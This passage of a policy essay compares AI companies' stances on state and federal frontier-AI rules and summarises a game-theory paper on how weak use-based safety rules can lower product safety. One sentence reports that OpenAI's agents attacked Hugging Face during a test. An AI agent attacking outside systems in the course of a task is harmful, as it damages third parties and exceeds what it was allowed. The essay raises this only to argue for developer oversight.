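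The revised bill has better prospects in the next Congress than in this one, because the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. But Trahan has not released the full text, and a Senate minority of 44 can still block most bills by refusing to end debate. Opponents of state laws therefore can't yet point to a federal law that would serve the same purpose.

### Who has backed a federal rule of equal strength?

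A company that objects only to state regulation should be willing to support similar duties in a federal law. The table compares several organizations' statements on state rules with the federal rules they are known to have supported. Public statements are an incomplete record, since a company may have told Congress more in private.

| Organization | Position on state rules | Federal rule it has supported | As strong as the state rule? |
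|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes to SB 1047 | Mandatory outside evaluation, with power for the authorities to block risky models | Yes, and stronger in some respects |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal regulation | Audits of the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act | Yes on audits, since September 2026 |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | A standards body to test models, proposed by Demis Hassabis | Depends on the body's powers |
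| Microsoft | Neutral on SB 1047 but preferred a national law | No specific duty reported | Unknown |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | No specific duty reported | No evidence of it |
| xAI | Sued to block California's training-data law | No specific duty reported | No evidence of it |
| CCIA | Opposed several state bills | A "minimally burdensome" national standard | Probably not |

None of the federal bills OpenAI named in 2024 imposed a safety duty, so the alternative it preferred didn't exist for about two years. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to early June 2026, advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. OpenAI partly did so when it endorsed the federal audits in September.

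OpenAI gave that endorsement when the FRONTIER Act still promised relief from new state duties. The revised bill would let stricter state laws survive. If OpenAI continues to support the audits, that will be good evidence that it wants the audits themselves. If it withdraws its support, critics could reasonably conclude that it mainly wanted preemption. Anthropic's motives are less in question, because it had already said that federal law should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

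CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the original bill. That doesn't prove that CCIA opposes the bill, but the trade association has asked for one national rule for years and could easily say which audit duty, if any, it would accept in return.

### Regulating uses instead of models

The third alternative, which a16z's Anjney Midha preferred in 2024, is to regulate what people do with AI. The same model might correct a student's grammar, where a mistake is trivial, and help a clinic decide which patients need a scan, where a mistake could kill someone. The clinic's regulator already knows a good deal about safe diagnosis, but there is no agreed definition of a safe general-purpose model. Rules on use would put the burden where harm occurs and spare developers who can't foresee what other people will do with their work.

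This argument is convincing for many harms. Employment law protects a job applicant whom an AI system has unfairly rejected better than a report on the model's hacking skills would. The EU's AI Act already sets requirements for high-risk products such as hiring software. It also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which shows that legislators can regulate both products and models.

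But rules on use would miss some of the dangers that frontier laws address. Criminals who use a model to attack a hospital are already breaking the law, and another rule is unlikely to stop them. People who steal a model's weights won't register as users. And OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them in a product. Only the developer could have prevented that. To cover such cases, a law on uses would have to count the developer's own testing as a use, and it would then be regulating model development.

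### How a weak rule on uses can backfire

Rules that cover only the use of AI may even make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, demonstrate this with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. Their game has a regulator and two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular purpose, such as medical screening. The simplest version treats safety as a single number and proceeds as follows:

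1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level b₀, at a cost of b₀².
4. The specialist raises safety to b₁, at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)².
5. The product earns revenue equal to b₁, because customers pay more for a safer product.

Either company can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything. The costs are squared because each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

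Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation. The specialist earns b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)², where b₀ is the safety level it receives from the developer and b₁ is the safety level of the finished product. It therefore does best by adding 0.25 to b₀. Knowing this, the developer also does best by providing 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the product would have had without the rule. The developer can stop working on safety, because the law makes the specialist do all of it. The specialist spends 0.2401 and receives 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer is better off, but the product is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

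The table gives the results of this and two stronger rules, using the formulas in the paper and an equal division of revenue.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
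| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weaker rule can do more damage than this loss of 0.01. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 makes the product a quarter less safe. Below 0.375 the developer prefers to carry on as before, so the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a richer game, in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found that rules backfired in some of those too.

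Some rules on use don't backfire in the model. A rule on the specialist alone can't reduce safety if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it. In the third row of the table, such a rule doubles the safety level, although the developer takes all the profit. Adding a duty for the developer keeps the same safety level and leaves both companies better off than they were without regulation.

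The companies can't reach that result with a simple promise, because once the developer has invested more in safety, the specialist earns more by breaking the agreement and doing less. Regulation prevents this, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated. This explanation of developers' support for mandatory review is more charitable than regulatory capture, though both could be true.

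The result depends on assumptions that may not all hold for frontier AI. Customers must be willing to pay for safety, or neither company would invest in it without a rule. The developer's safety work must also be a good substitute for the specialist's. That may be true of preventing false medical advice, but a clinic can't do much to prevent the theft of a developer's weights. The costs follow a particular mathematical form, although the proof should work for similar ones. The model also leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and competition between developers, who might lose customers if they stopped working on safety. Laufer and colleagues don't test the model against how real companies behave, so it shows that a rule can backfire but not how often this happens.

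The most important assumption for the debate over review is that companies obey the rules because penalties are strict. A regulator can punish a developer for falling below a minimum safety level only if it knows how safe the developer's model is. In the game the regulator knows this automatically, but a real one would have to rely on the developer's word or send someone to check.
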